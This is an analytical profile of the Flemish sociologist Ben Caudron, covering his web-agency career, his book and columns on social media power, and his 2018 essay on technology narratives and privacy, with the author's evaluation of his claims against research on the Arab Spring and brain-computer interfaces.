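# Ben Caudron, Flemish sociologist and columnist on the digital society

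## From web entrepreneur to lecturer and columnist

Ben Caudron is a Flemish sociologist who writes about technology and power. At the end of 1993 he and his brother Jo started The Reference, one of Belgium's first web companies. He later taught at the Erasmushogeschool Brussel, a Flemish university college (*hogeschool*), which is distinct from a university and offers mainly professional degrees. He has published a book of essays on social media, *Niet leuk?* (2012, roughly "Not fun?"), a long essay on privacy (2018) and columns in the Belgian press, all in Dutch.

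Caudron makes the same few complaints throughout this work. He says social media companies impose rules of conduct on their users. Entrepreneurs and politicians, he argues, describe technology as a force that nobody can steer, and so avoid answering for their own decisions. He also argues that how much privacy people have depends on who has the power to set the terms. He writes as an essayist, with jokes and a good deal of indignation. He has first-hand experience of part of the industry, though not the part he criticises most.

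### The Reference

The brothers started the company with some friends in a living room near Dendermonde, a town in East Flanders. (Jo Caudron is himself a consultant and author, but the book, essay and columns discussed here are Ben's.) The fullest account of the early days is *Happy silver birthday, The Reference!*, a cheerful anniversary piece from Emakina, the agency group that the company later joined. Netscape, whose browser would bring the web to a mass public, did not exist yet, and people reached the internet through slow, noisy modems. The brothers asked Belgacom, the national telephone company, for an ISDN line, a faster digital connection, and Belgacom had to dig up the main road to lay it.

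The brothers first meant to find information on the internet for clients, which is why the company was called The Reference. That service had one customer. Then Jan Van Den Bergh of the advertising agency Quattro invited them to build a website, and they switched to putting information on the internet. According to Emakina, the sites that followed included those of the business newspaper De Tijd, Cera Bank, the radio station Studio Brussel, the chemicals company BASF, the Dutch theme park De Efteling and the health insurance fund CM.

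A web agency in those years designed and built sites for organisations that wanted to be online but had nobody who knew how. Caudron describes the trade in his essay on privacy, *Privacy in de digitale economie* (2018). Once commercial parties could use the internet, he writes, telecom operators rented out infrastructure to gatekeepers, who sold tickets to the few people interested. Because nobody pays for access to an empty space, he continues, digital agencies soon appeared and earned their money by dividing cyberspace into lots for companies from the "traditional economy". His verb, *verkavelen*, is the ordinary Dutch word for dividing land into building plots. Caudron does not mention in the passage that he had been in this business himself.

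Caudron adds that in this phase the money came from the residents of cyberspace, the companies that wanted a site, and from its visitors, the subscribers who wanted access. There was barely an economy to speak of. Google and Facebook later made their fortunes from users' searches, attention and data, the business he mostly writes against. The Reference therefore gave him first-hand knowledge of how Belgian companies came to the web, but not of how a platform works from the inside.

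The agency's work soon spread beyond websites. In a birthday tribute, its parent group Emakina credits it with Belgium's first projects in e-commerce, "cyber tv" and WAP (an early, stripped-down web for mobile phones), as well as the country's first online newsletter and first television vote by text message. The tribute is weak evidence that the agency was first, but it is more useful as a list of the work a web agency could take on within a few years.

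The first chapter of *Niet leuk?* tells the company's story from the founder's side, and Peter Mechant summarises it in *Boekbespreking “Niet leuk?”*, a review written at Ghent University. What Mechant calls the first Flemish "new media" company started well, but "sharks" and then "vultures" brought it close to collapse. Mechant says Caudron describes the decline very vividly, but his summary does not identify the sharks or the vultures.

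Emakina attributes the same trouble to the bursting of the digital bubble and the hard times that came with it, and says that a later chief executive, Alexander Van de Rostyne, made the company "a lean mean machine". Caudron's version is compatible with this, but in his chapter he blames people. He does so again in his 2018 account of the dot-com years, where he criticises investment advisers who insisted that profits were only a matter of time, or who treated anyone asking about profits as ignorant, and investors who were too afraid of missing out to check. (He places the crash shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the Nasdaq, the American exchange where most of the technology shares traded, had peaked in March 2000.) Mechant's summary does not make clear whether these people are the sharks.

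Neither account gives a date for Ben Caudron's departure, and neither mentions the brothers at Emakina after the bubble burst. The company recovered and became part of Emakina Group in 2007, when Anja Cappelle took over the management with about 30 staff. By its twenty-fifth anniversary, Emakina had 170 staff, a head office in Ghent, teams in Antwerp and New York, and an American agency acquired in 2018. At the anniversary party, Cappelle announced a new data and AI team to help clients get business value out of their data. Around the same time, Caudron, who had co-founded the company, published an essay against what he calls data capitalism, an economy in which a few dominant companies profit by turning people's behaviour into data.

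The Reference announced in *Redefining digital experiences*, a notice dated 9 September 2025, that it was continuing with the same team under the name Empathy Lab, a brand of the American software-services firm EPAM.

### Teaching and speaking

Caudron's second career is harder to date than his first. Mechant, reviewing the 2012 book, describes him as a sociologist, a digital veteran and a Frank Zappa fan, but does not mention a teaching post. The author note printed with Caudron's 2018 essay describes him as a professor at the Erasmushogeschool Brussel, where as a sociologist he examines technology and its effects on society. *Ben M. Caudron*, a speaker profile on The DropTimes, a news site for web developers, also calls him "head of the program", without naming the programme, and says he regularly writes columns and essays. None of the three sources gives a university or a year for his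 sociology degree. A hogeschool is distinct from a university, so "professor" here does not imply a university chair.

Caudron's 2018 essay appeared in a volume from Denktank Minerva, a progressive Belgian think tank, on how digital technology would affect work, taxation, mobility and privacy. Most of the other contributors were academics, including labour lawyers from KU Leuven and a professor of innovation studies from Utrecht. Caudron was evidently included as a critic of the debate itself, since he spends most of his pages on language and on the interests of the people who use it. The next chapter, also on privacy, is by Geert Mareels, who had been responsible for e-government in Flanders until 2015. It discusses particular regulations and apps and ends with practical proposals, such as wiping young people's posts from the internet when they turn eighteen.

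He has also taken his arguments back to people who build websites. Belgian users of Drupal, a free, open-source system for managing website content, hold an annual conference. The DropTimes reported in *DrupalCamp Belgium Reveals Keynote Speakers for 2024 Edition in Ghent* that the organisers had announced Caudron as one of four keynote speakers for 10 and 11 May 2024. He was the only sociologist among them; the others were the web security trainer Philippe De Ryck, the entrepreneur and free-software advocate Jutta Horstman, and Tobie Langel, who works on open source and technical standards.

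### The columns

In his notes to the 2018 essay on privacy, Caudron cites six of his own press pieces, published between February 2015 and June 2016. Three appeared in MO*, a Flemish magazine and website about world affairs, one in Data News, an IT news site hosted by the weekly magazine Knack, and two in De Tijd, the business daily whose website The Reference had once built. He cited them to support particular sentences, so they are a poor measure of how much or how widely he wrote.

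| Date | Outlet | Title | What Caudron cites it for in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February 2015 | MO* | "Angst en fetisjen" (Fear and fetishes) | Governments that shrink privacy in the name of safety |
| 5 March 2015 | Data News | "Transparantie? Graag!" (Transparency? Yes, please!) | The claim that privacy debates hold back Belgium's digitalisation |
| 29 April 2015 | MO* | "Rendement is de echte academische fictie" (Returns are the real academic fiction) | The elasticity of the word "digital" |
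| 30 September 2015 | MO* | "Twitterlessen van Cameron: veiligheid, veiligheid, veiligheid!" (Twitter lessons from Cameron: security, security, security!) | Governments that shrink privacy in the name of safety |
| 24 February 2016 | De Tijd | "Als de vos de passie preekt" (When the fox preaches the Passion) | Facebook's announcements of better privacy protection |
| 15 June 2016 | De Tijd | "Ik reken op evenwicht bij de staatssecretaris voor Privacy" (I am counting on balance from the state secretary for privacy) | The privacy policy of State Secretary De Backer |

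The fox comes from a Dutch proverb that warns the farmer to watch his geese. In the essay the fox is Mark Zuckerberg, whose privacy improvements Caudron attributes to lost public trust and the threat of prosecution. Half of these pieces appeared in business and IT news outlets, many of whose readers presumably earned their living from the developments he was attacking.

The MO* column of 29 April 2015 differs a little from the others because it is about the university. Its title dismisses *rendement*, which means both financial return and efficiency, as the real fiction of academic life. Caudron cites the column in 2018 alongside a slogan he finds absurd, that universities "will be digital or will no longer be at all". He sees the slogan as evidence that "digital" can now mean almost anything.

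Caudron returns to the theme near the end of the essay, where he asks who might help the public understand the digital economy and concludes that schools and universities are in no state to do it. He writes that efficiency thinking has a stranglehold on education and puts institutions under growing financial pressure. They also suffer from the belief that education should adapt itself entirely to the wishes of the labour market, and from stories in which every problem has a technological solution. Institutions use gadgets to lure students away from one another. He says critical studies of educational technology seem to have trouble reaching the people in charge. He closes the passage with "Let's blend", a jab at blended learning, which mixes classroom and online teaching.

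The argument is reasonably coherent. An institution that depends on recruiting students for its income has a reason to buy whatever looks modern, and little reason to look for research evidence that the purchase was pointless. But Caudron names none of the critical studies and gives no figures on budgets or recruitment. His only support is his own experience of working in such an institution, which he does not describe.

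## The power of social media companies: the book Niet leuk?

The full title of Caudron's 2012 book is *Niet leuk? Mijmeringen over nieuwe media, mensen en macht* ("Musings on new media, people and power"). The title presumably plays on Facebook's like button, which reads "Vind ik leuk" in Dutch. Pelckmans published the 236-page book, which consists of nine essays and an introduction by the Flemish journalist Walter Zinzen. Caudron warns at the start that he wants to provoke and does not claim to be scientific, since the essays contain too little analysis and too much opinion.

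The main source on the book's contents is a review by Mechant, who accepted the disclaimer but still checked some of the opinions against social science. He worked at MICT, a Ghent research group that, according to imec's *MICT*, studies how people use and experience digital technology. His review covers the nine essays in under three pages, so Caudron may defend individual steps in his arguments better in the book than the review suggests.

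Mechant calls the book versatile and entertaining, and thinks it can turn unsuspecting internet users into conscious online citizens. He enjoyed the asides, including one on the origins of the computer and another about Apple's suppliers, who supposedly responded to suicides at work by nailing the factory windows shut. He also noticed that Caudron had promoted the book with a website, a Facebook page and a social media campaign. Caudron calls Apple, Google, Twitter and Facebook "black holes" because they swallow all the available energy on the web, and if he is right, an author who wants to reach people online has little choice but to use such platforms.

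### What social media gave ordinary users

After an essay on The Reference and another on the use of technology inside companies, Caudron turns to social media. He describes them as a mix of profiles, connections (mutual or not) and sharing. He grants that they adapted the web to ordinary people, but says the liberation they were supposed to bring has largely not happened.

Mechant adds a drawback that Caudron does not consider. In the early days of the web, people who wanted a page of their own had to write it in HTML and CSS, the languages that set a page's content and appearance. The result was often clumsy, but they had made it themselves. On a social network they fill in a form. Mechant cites the media scholar Jill Rettberg, who calls this "mass customization", in which everyone gets a personal page made from the same template. He also cites work by Andrew Hudson-Smith and colleagues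 on how far users have lost their earlier sense of ownership.

This omission is surprising because Caudron once made his living building websites for individual clients. Discussing the point would also have helped his case, since before any moderator looks at a post, the designers of a profile page have already chosen which facts about a person get a field.

### Facebook, the stencil machine and the Arab Spring

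Caudron blames the older media for part of the platforms' rise. He argues that newspapers and broadcasters fed social media the way small birds feed a cuckoo chick, and so raised a rival they could no longer beat. As an example, he says radio and television glorified social media during the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in Tunisia in late 2010 and forced out Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, in February 2011. Caudron writes that Facebook had as much to do with the events in Tunisia and Egypt as the stencil machine had to do with the student revolt of the 1960s, or the horse with the American revolution.

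Mechant replies that the line is catchy but distorts the truth. He says research shows that social media did play a role by opening up new sources of information, amplifying the flow of news and spreading stories of martyrdom around the world.

Caudron and Mechant may disagree less than they seem to. Students in the 1960s did print their leaflets on stencil machines. Caudron could mean that Facebook was a handy tool in an uprising with other causes, or that it made no difference worth mentioning. Mechant's objection works only against the second reading, and the evidence for the two readings is quite different.

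One study he cites, *Social Media and the Decision to Participate in Political Protest* (Tufekci and Wilson, 2012), surveyed people who had demonstrated in Cairo's Tahrir Square. The team began interviewing less than two weeks after Mubarak resigned, while there was still violence in the streets. The interviewers first approached people in the open around the square. After about 100 interviews, they switched to snowball sampling, in which each respondent refers the researchers to others, because they were being interrupted and participants were anxious. They collected 1,050 usable questionnaires.

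Nearly half of these protesters (48.4%) first heard about the demonstrations from someone face to face. Another 28.3% heard through Facebook, 13.1% by telephone and only 4% from satellite television. About half the sample used Facebook to communicate about the protests, and a quarter used it to share their own pictures or videos of the protests.

Tufekci and Wilson then asked who had attended the first day of the protests, 25 January. They consider that day crucial because small protests are the most dangerous under an autocracy, where the police can isolate or crush them, and a large first crowd makes it safer for others to follow. About 36% of the sample had attended. The odds of having attended were about 1.4 times as high among people who used Facebook to communicate about the protests as among those who did not, after adjusting for age, sex, education, internet access and the use of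 other media. For someone who would otherwise have had a 36% chance of going, that means a chance of roughly 44%. The figure for Twitter was almost identical, and those for blogs and the telephone were slightly higher.

Tufekci and Wilson overstate their findings when they write in their abstract that social media use "greatly increased" the odds of protesting on the first day. In the proof version, the threshold for most of these effects is p < 0.10, looser than the customary 0.05. People who first heard the news on Facebook were also no more likely to turn up on the first day than people who heard it in person. A larger problem is that everyone in the survey had protested, so it can be used to compare early protesters with late ones but not to explain why some Egyptians protested while others stayed at home. Tufekci and Wilson also say that nobody can know how representative the sample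 was.

A later study, *Social media in the 2011 Egyptian uprising* (Brym, Godbout and colleagues, 2014), does include people who stayed at home. It used a nationally representative Gallup poll of 1,005 Egyptians from late March and early April 2011 to compare 110 people who had supported and joined the protests with 702 who had supported them without taking part. Demonstrators were more likely to have got protest news from Facebook or Twitter (19% against 7%), but that difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors. The strongest predictor was volunteering for an organisation, which multiplied the odds of having demonstrated by about 4.6. Being a man multiplied them by 2.9 and living in a big city or its suburbs by 2.1. Two measures connected with new media, getting protest news by text message and trusting new media as a source, each still roughly doubled the odds.

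Brym and colleagues conclude that new media played a significant role in the uprising but that social media were not among its major causes. They admit that some people may have turned to social media because they had been to a demonstration. The same problem may also apply to their strongest result, though they do not say so. Weeks after Mubarak's fall, Gallup asked people whether they had volunteered in the past month, so some respondents may have started volunteering because of the revolution.

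Caudron's line is therefore fairly accurate about the causes of the revolution. Even Wael Ghonim, an internet activist and Google marketing executive, said it "would have happened anyway". But the line is wrong about Facebook's usefulness, because more than a quarter of the surveyed protesters learned from Facebook where to be, and the site probably helped to fill the square on the first day.

The evidence supports his complaint about journalists even more strongly. Brym and colleagues write that American commentary crediting Facebook and Twitter probably reflects the "triumphalist biases" of the country's mass media more than the sources of the protest. They cite an April 2011 survey in which 84% of Egyptians named television as their main source of news on the uprising, and 6% named Facebook. They also cite an analysis of shortened links posted under the main Twitter hashtag for the protests,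 in which only 14% of the clicks came from inside Egypt. Much of what foreign journalists saw on Twitter was evidently addressed to people like them.

The cuckoo comparison is less exact, because television had its own good reasons to take an interest in Facebook. A cuckoo chick gives its foster parents nothing, but Tufekci and Wilson describe how the news channel Al-Jazeera often replayed videos from social media, which let it cover places where it had no reporter.

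### Privatised norms and values

Caudron's case against the companies themselves is in a chapter called "Geprivatiseerde normen en waarden" (privatised norms and values). By this he means rules of conduct that companies set for their users through their products. Mechant calls him a conflict thinker, a sociologist who looks for the struggle between groups behind any social order. On that view, values are expressed in norms and behaviour, and the norms at any given time are the temporary result of a struggle that those in charge usually win. Companies have now entered this struggle. Caudron writes that they deliver their values free of charge along with their products and services. These values are Anglo-Saxon and corporate, and Flemish users have no say in them.

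He gives three examples. Apple censored an app of *Suske en Wiske*, a Flemish comic series that generations of children have grown up with, because the title *De Zwarte Madam* ("The Black Lady") might offend. Facebook blocked a humorous photomontage of Joseph Ratzinger, then Pope Benedict XVI. Amazon removed the publications of WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, from its online store.

Of the three companies, only Facebook runs a social network. Apple and Amazon appear here as shopkeepers. In all the cases, a company controls a place through which others have to pass to reach the public. However, shopkeepers have always refused to stock some things, and few people would call a bookseller's taste a privatised norm. The argument therefore also needs the premise that there are hardly any other shops to go to. Mechant's summary mentions no figures on how dominant the companies were,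 so this premise has to rest on Caudron's "black holes".

A similar Belgian case from the early days of the iPad suggests that Caudron had found a real pattern. *Apple comes under fire for gay kiss censorship*, published by the free-speech organisation Index on Censorship, describes an app of Tom Bouden's comic-strip version of *The Importance of Being Earnest* in which black patches covered the panels of two men kissing. Buyers objected that Apple had allowed more explicit comics. Apple had also rejected the German magazine Stern because it prints topless photographs. German newsagents sold Stern without any fuss, so its rejection is close to what Caudron had in mind, with an American company's rules overriding what was acceptable locally.

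But the Bouden affair ended with Apple asking the developers to resubmit the original drawings, so public complaints had evidently had some effect. A conflict thinker could accept this, since the side that usually wins a struggle can sometimes lose. The decision still lay with Apple, and the affair gave readers no right to a different outcome next time.

### Distraction and self-reliance

Caudron also criticises social media users. He starts from a view he takes from the linguist and political critic Noam Chomsky, that democracy works only if everyone who takes part in politics has equal access to information. New media could help provide that access, but he says most people fill them with stupidity instead of using them to spread alternative accounts of events or unfiltered messages. In a chapter entitled "De culturele celebratie van stupiditeit" (the cultural celebration of stupidity),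 he argues that users are missing a chance to break a "spiral of disciplining through distraction", in which empty entertainment keeps people in line. Mechant compares this with *The Cult of the Amateur*, Andrew Keen's 2007 polemic against what amateurs put on the web.

The Egyptian evidence gives some reason to think that trivia on social media can help political activity. Tufekci and Wilson cite the internet researcher Ethan Zuckerman's argument that a platform without a political purpose may serve dissidents better than a political one, because the authorities find it harder to single out and its users do not seem preoccupied with a narrow cause. On Egyptian Facebook, political discussion flourished among pictures of children and animals. Activists could also reach all their acquaintances there, while the early political bloggers had mostly reached one another. Caudron was writing for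 Flemish readers, who do not need to hide their politics from the authorities, so his complaint has more force for them. Even so, he seems to assume that frivolous and political uses compete for the same space, whereas in Egypt the frivolous uses had helped to gather an audience for political discussion.

After a chapter on governments' efforts to gain more control over the internet, Caudron turns to what he calls the "intimate dance" of people and technology, and argues that technology, including the internet, is neutral. He therefore wants people to become self-reliant, above all in their use of technology, rather than asking for more regulation or stricter laws. He argues that users can make their own norms online again only if everyone involved knows what they are doing. This requires media literacy, the ability to understand and judge media, including the commercial interests behind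 them. He wants adults to teach children to be critical and to explain that media companies are businesses that do not put the consumer first. Mechant remarks that Flanders was already working hard on this, and mentions the research project EMSOC, the Click Safe platform of the child-protection organisation Child Focus, and a newly founded knowledge centre for media literacy.

This fits badly with the chapter on privatised norms. If companies deliver their values along with their products, the products are not neutral for the people who use them. Caudron could answer that the internet itself is neutral and only the rules companies put on top of it are not. That distinction is reasonable, but most people in 2012 used the internet through those companies.

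Media literacy also does not solve the problem of power. A Facebook user who understands why the company blocked the picture of the pope still cannot post it. She can leave and lose touch with everyone who stays, or she can complain along with others, as Bouden's readers did. Media literacy would help her see these options but would not improve them. Caudron believes that the winners of a struggle set the norms, so it is surprising that he puts so little weight here on the means by which weaker parties usually win, such as organisation and law. He may have trusted governments no more than companies, but by his 2018 essay on privacy he had changed his mind about who is responsible.

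## The stories that sell technology

Caudron devotes most of the first ten pages of his 2018 essay on privacy to brain scanners, implants and the history of the web economy. He thinks people cannot discuss privacy seriously until they have taken apart the stories that entrepreneurs and politicians tell about technology. He writes that these stories matter and the technology itself does not really, and that the stories are usually about "supposed solutions to supposed problems" and have little to do with how the digital economy works.

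His examples are three 2017 plans for reading brains or connecting them to computers, from Facebook's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Mary Lou Jepsen, an engineer who had worked at Google. Caudron says all three are examples of solutionism, a word he borrows from the technology critic Evgeny Morozov for the urge to sell technology as the ultimate solution. He says most of the problems involved do not exist until somebody has a product that solves them. He accepts that a new technology sometimes does help with an existing problem, but says its promoters still separate the problem from its social and political setting and present it as one that only technology can solve. Morozov calls this depoliticisation, and Caudron thinks it explains why so many policymakers are fond of technology.

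### Typing by thought

In Caudron's telling, Zuckerberg worries about people who walk into lamp posts or knock over grandmothers because they have to answer a WhatsApp message at once. Caudron agrees this is a nuisance, and says Zuckerberg could have made his apps less addictive. Instead, Zuckerberg blames the interface, because people still need their fingers to use Facebook. He wants a device that takes thoughts straight from the head and stores them in the company's databases. Caudron adds that this would mean fewer typing errors and many times more data to mine.

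Facebook's own description was more careful. *F8 2017* (2017), its summary of announcements at its developers' conference, gives the goal as typing 100 words a minute "straight from your brain", using wearable sensors and no surgery. It states that the system would decode only words that users had already decided to share by sending them to the brain's speech centre, not "random thoughts". Caudron leaves this out. His version is closer to Zuckerberg's 2015 prediction, quoted in BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Wants To Read Your Mind* (2017), that people would one day send each other "full rich thoughts". The summary does not explain what Facebook would do with the brain signals it collected, so Caudron had reason to ask.

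Caudron also leaves out a possible use, helping disabled people. His joke about lamp posts fits only texting a friend without taking out a phone. Regina Dugan, who led the project, mentioned both uses, according to Fortune's *Facebook Is Working on Some Brainy Technology* (2017).

Facebook gave up the plan in July 2021. Facebook's *BCI milestone* (2021), on brain-computer interfaces, describes a prototype that shone near-infrared light into the head to measure blood oxygen, an indirect sign of brain activity. The company still believed in the long-term potential of such headsets but turned to wristbands because they had a "nearer-term path to market". These pick up the electrical signals that travel down the arm when someone decides to move a finger. Facebook later renamed itself Meta, and by January 2026 people could buy a wristband to control its smart glasses. The University of Utah's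 *U of U and Meta launch research to enable TetraSki* (2026) announced a study of the wristband's use by people with different levels of hand mobility.

The abandoned project did help a patient. Facebook had funded and advised a team at the University of California, San Francisco, whose surgeons placed electrodes on the brain of a man paralysed by strokes more than 16 years earlier. He had been typing with a cumbersome device on his head, but now when he tried to speak, the words appeared on a screen. Facebook stressed that the university kept all the data and that the company had no interest in selling implants.

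Meta's researchers have since returned to decoding typing from brain signals, now giving patients' needs as the main reason. In *Brain-to-Text Decoding*, Lévy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first discuss people who can no longer speak or move and the dangers of brain surgery, then decode sentences typed by 35 healthy volunteers. A second version, tested on nine healthy volunteers, got 39% of words wrong on average and 22% for the best participant, according to The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants*. It needs a room-sized scanner and does not work in real time. It also learns from people typing, which its intended users cannot do, as The Next Web's *Meta’s AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026) points out. That mismatch gives some support to Caudron's suspicion that companies find the problem after the product,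 although being unable to speak is a real problem that no company invented.

### Neuralink and the threat from AI

Caudron finds Musk vaguer than Zuckerberg. Musk founded Neuralink to connect people and computers through implants, but does not say clearly why. Caudron guesses that Neuralink, like moving to Mars, is part of Musk's plan to save humanity single-handedly. He also links it to the transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and hope to upload the brain's contents to the cloud and live forever.

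Musk had also suggested that joining human brains to smart machines might avert the threat he saw in artificial intelligence. Caudron summarizes this in English as "If you can't beat them, merge with them." He objects that Musk does not say how desirable it is to build a society in which people must merge with digital intelligence or fall hopelessly behind. Caudron says nothing more about AI in the 2018 essay, and these few lines do not amount to a position on it. Later statements by him on the subject are hard to find on the open web, though Belgian newspaper archives may hold some.

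It is a good question, but Musk has the obvious answer that a society of merged people may be unattractive and still be better than one at the mercy of machines. Caudron doesn't rebut that answer, because he doesn't say whether he thinks the threat is real or whether people could deal with it in some other way, such as by limiting what companies may build. Still, merging makes most sense as a remedy if smarter machines are coming whatever anyone decides, and Caudron attacks that kind of assumption a few pages later.

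Neuralink itself has become a medical company, at least for now. Silverman, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, describes how a robot inserts flexible threads with electrodes into the brain. Software translates the brain activity that accompanies an intended movement into computer commands. In November 2026, after work with more than 30 participants, the company announced that the FDA, the American regulator, had allowed it to start a pivotal trial. Such a trial can support an application to sell a device. People with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling voluntary movement, may be eligible for Neuralink's trial. The implant remains experimental and does not cure paralysis or restore movement.

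The need is clear in Britain, where seven people have joined a Neuralink trial. One participant, quoted by UCLH, the London hospital group running the trial, says everyone in that position keeps trying to move parts of their body, looking for some recovery. A computer now responds when the participant thinks of moving a hand left or right.

For these patients the charge of solutionism mostly fails. Caudron's exceptions allow for the problem being real, but he would still have to show that Neuralink wrongly presents it as one for technology alone. No political decision will give someone with ALS the use of their hands. Politics does affect who pays for an implant, who maintains it if the company stops supporting it and who may use the recordings. To some extent it also affects the need itself. William Muirhead, a neurosurgeon on the trial, argues in UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven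 patients now participating in Neuralink trial* that in an increasingly digital world, being able to navigate technology is a vital part of personal agency. He is surely right, and one reason is that governments and companies have moved so many services onto screens.

Caudron's question to Musk was about healthy people, so the medical results do not settle it. In an investor's profile of Neuralink, Contrary Research reports that the company plans to explore voluntary implants for cognitive or physical enhancement once it has shown consistent safety in patients. If so, the trials are also a step towards the society Caudron wanted people to discuss beforehand.

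### The ski hat

Jepsen had founded Openwater to replace bulky MRI scanners with wearable imaging technology, which she wanted to put in a ski hat. Caudron calls it very sensible of her to cite health as the motive, because in his view no other argument works as well for getting people to embrace useless technology. He adds that Jepsen apparently never asks whether anyone needs permanent brain monitoring.

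Health was only part of Jepsen's pitch. IBTimes UK's *Armed with a woolly hat* reports that she had no working prototype, that the hat would use infrared light to follow the flow of oxygen, and that the ultimate goal was telepathy, which she expected by about 2025. So Caudron could have made his case more easily with telepathy, which few people had felt a need for, than with health. His remark about her motives is also unfair, because she has better reasons than most people to care about brain imaging. MIT Media Lab's *Dr. Mary Lou Jepsen* recounts that she was ill for much of her childhood and that doctors found a brain tumour when she was in her twenties.

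Telepathy had not arrived by 2025. In a March 2025 press release from Openwater, Jepsen said that "improving healthcare for everyone" had inspired her to start the company. In September she gave a talk in Boston wearing a headset that, by her account, was using ultrasound to stimulate neurons two inches behind her forehead. *Open Source Health* (Jepsen, 2025), her summary of the talk, presents the headset as a "universal device" that could treat conditions from depression to cancer, and does not mention telepathy. She says the treatment put "a large percentage" of patients with severe depression into lasting remission, but does not give the number. The cancer results she describes come from mice and laboratory tissue.

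The infrared light has a more modest use in detecting strokes. Clinical Research News' *Non-Invasive Medical Devices Show Clinical Promise Across Multiple Indications* (2025) reports that in published trials an Openwater device detected blockages of large blood vessels, a cause of stroke, much better than the usual check for a drooping face or slurred speech. The company's chief executive expected the FDA to approve this use within a couple of years. A device that helps ambulance crews recognise a stroke is useful and addresses a real problem.

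Other entrepreneurs have taken up the telepathy story. *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026), a blog post by the start-up Aleph, raises the prospect of "a telepathic future" and promises MRI-level detail without drilling into the skull. So far, the company has published a detailed image of the blood vessels in a living brain.

The projects turned out differently, which counts against Caudron's claim that technology does not really matter. All three founders had promised a closer link between brain and machine. Facebook dropped its headset because a wristband could go on sale sooner, Neuralink's electrodes worked well enough for a late-stage trial, and Openwater's light proved useful for detecting strokes. Explaining these outcomes requires looking at what the devices could measure and what they cost to develop. Caudron's claim works better as a comment on 2017, when the public had little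 except the stories to judge by.

### Who benefits from determinism

Caudron believes the cheerful stories that sell technology assume human beings are doomed to fail unless technology saves them. He quotes a local entrepreneur who called falling in love "genetic matching for dummies" and promised that DNA sequencing would soon do it better. Caudron replies that this confuses genetics with neurology and ignores how much of love is social. He also criticises the entrepreneur Max Levchin, who he says regards people as an underused "analogue source" of data and regrets that they leave traces only when they do something. He says the investor Peter Thiel would like to run society as a Silicon Valley company under a benevolent dictator.

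Caudron argues that these stories persuade because people in Western culture already think about technology and the economy in deterministic terms. Technological determinism is the belief that technology develops by its own logic and that society can only adapt. It goes together with reification, the treatment of something made of human decisions as a thing that acts by itself. For example, people say that "the economy" demands something when they mean that certain employers or investors want it. Caudron calls the resulting talk the "Borg Complex", a term he borrows from the American writer Michael Sacasas. It refers to the aliens in Star Trek who announce that resistance is futile. In the case of privacy, the message is that the growth of the digital economy unavoidably erodes it.

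Companies benefit because they can deny that they made choices, and that profit almost always guided those choices. They can also avoid responsibility for the harm by blaming the technology. Politicians benefit too. Caudron thinks they have a duty to mediate between business and the rest of society but would rather not perform it, so they claim to be at the mercy of "the market" or "progress". It suits them best, he adds, if nobody then asks what gives them their legitimacy.

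He recommends asking of any such story who is involved, which conflicting interests they are pursuing, and how they gain and use power. He also recommends asking what a speaker means by a phrase like "digital economy" and what purpose it serves. These questions also apply to newer claims, such as Jepsen's complaint that health care is "structured against innovation", which treats regulators, hospitals and insurers as a single obstacle. Some of them are slow because they want proof that a device works before patients rely on it, and Openwater has an interest in faster approval. She may still be right that the process takes too long.

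### From the "new economy" to data capitalism

Caudron is equally suspicious of the names given to business on the web. In the 1990s promoters called it the "new economy", although Amazon was one of the few companies that managed to earn money by turning internet users into shoppers. After the crash, a younger generation of entrepreneurs saw that users could be the raw material. They built what he calls a hall of mirrors, where people could try out identities, win approval and belong to a group. Google earned money from users' searches and Facebook from their "virtual grooming", a comparison with apes picking through one another's fur. Attention became valuable because people who stayed longer left more traces for the owners to sell.

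The winners then shut users into walled gardens, copied rivals or bought them up, and kept prompting people to post. They especially wanted photographs, which provoked more emotion than text and so drew more clicks. Once people carried the web on their phones, marketers called all this "sharing", and evangelists made anyone who held back look like a thief. Caudron calls this phase the "sharing economy", although most people use that term for services such as Airbnb, where people rent out their homes.

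This prepared the way for data capitalism, a term for which Caudron cites Morozov. Its near-monopolies have no interest in privacy. He says they long ago stopped using people's data to improve their services and now exploit it for parties who believe big data is the new source of truth. That is too sweeping, since a navigation app needs data from drivers to find traffic jams. He is more convincing on competition, where he argues that data gives the largest companies a growing advantage over everyone else.

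This history is also quite deterministic. Caudron begins by saying that "it was decided" to let businesses use the internet, but not who decided. (It was largely the American government, which had funded the main network and restricted commercial traffic on it.) Each phase then leads smoothly to the next, and no court, parliament or competitor changes the course of events. Users mostly fall for what they are offered. By the end, data capitalism "dominates", although Caudron has just warned readers against treating "the digital economy" as a single thing with a power to act.

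However, he does not believe that the outcome was inevitable. Throughout his history, entrepreneurs choose to build, copy and buy, and on his opening page he hopes that policymakers will this time see early enough that a new technology is not always desirable. But he includes no example of politicians limiting a technology or users refusing one, so readers get little idea of how to do either.

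## Privacy and who should protect it

In the second half of his 2018 essay, Caudron defines privacy as the degree of freedom people have to decide what information they share. He equates this with the right to be let alone, which the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis defended in an 1890 article. The two are not quite the same, because a company that keeps a file on a man without his agreement and never opens it lets him alone but still denies him that decision. Most of Caudron's complaints are about people losing the freedom to decide.

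He also calls privacy a social construction, meaning that people and groups, often the most powerful ones, define it. He argues that to understand privacy, one must first find out who has the means to decide what counts as private, justify that choice and impose it on everyone else. He thinks this explains why debates about privacy are so laborious.

Caudron's definition of privacy is hard to reconcile with his theory that the powerful decide what privacy means. If they do, a company that changes the meaning has not destroyed anything, yet he writes throughout of the demolition of privacy. He could answer that the freedom to decide is real and that society only makes the rules about how far others must respect it. He doesn't say this, but his contrast between friends and companies depends on something like it.

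### Friends, companies and an office party

Caudron writes that privacy among friends follows unwritten rules, with no terms and conditions to sign. People learn these rules by belonging to the group, and new friends adjust to each other's expectations almost without noticing. Someone who breaks the rules may lose a friend but faces no formal penalty.

People also depend more and more on organisations they cannot know in this way, and there political and economic actors set the terms. Users sign away their rights by accepting companies' conditions of use, which hardly anyone would read. Governments keep reducing what citizens can keep private from the state, and say that this makes everyone safer. Caudron calls this the security mantra and had written about it several times for MO*. In his view, fear has always helped those in power who care little for other people's discretion.

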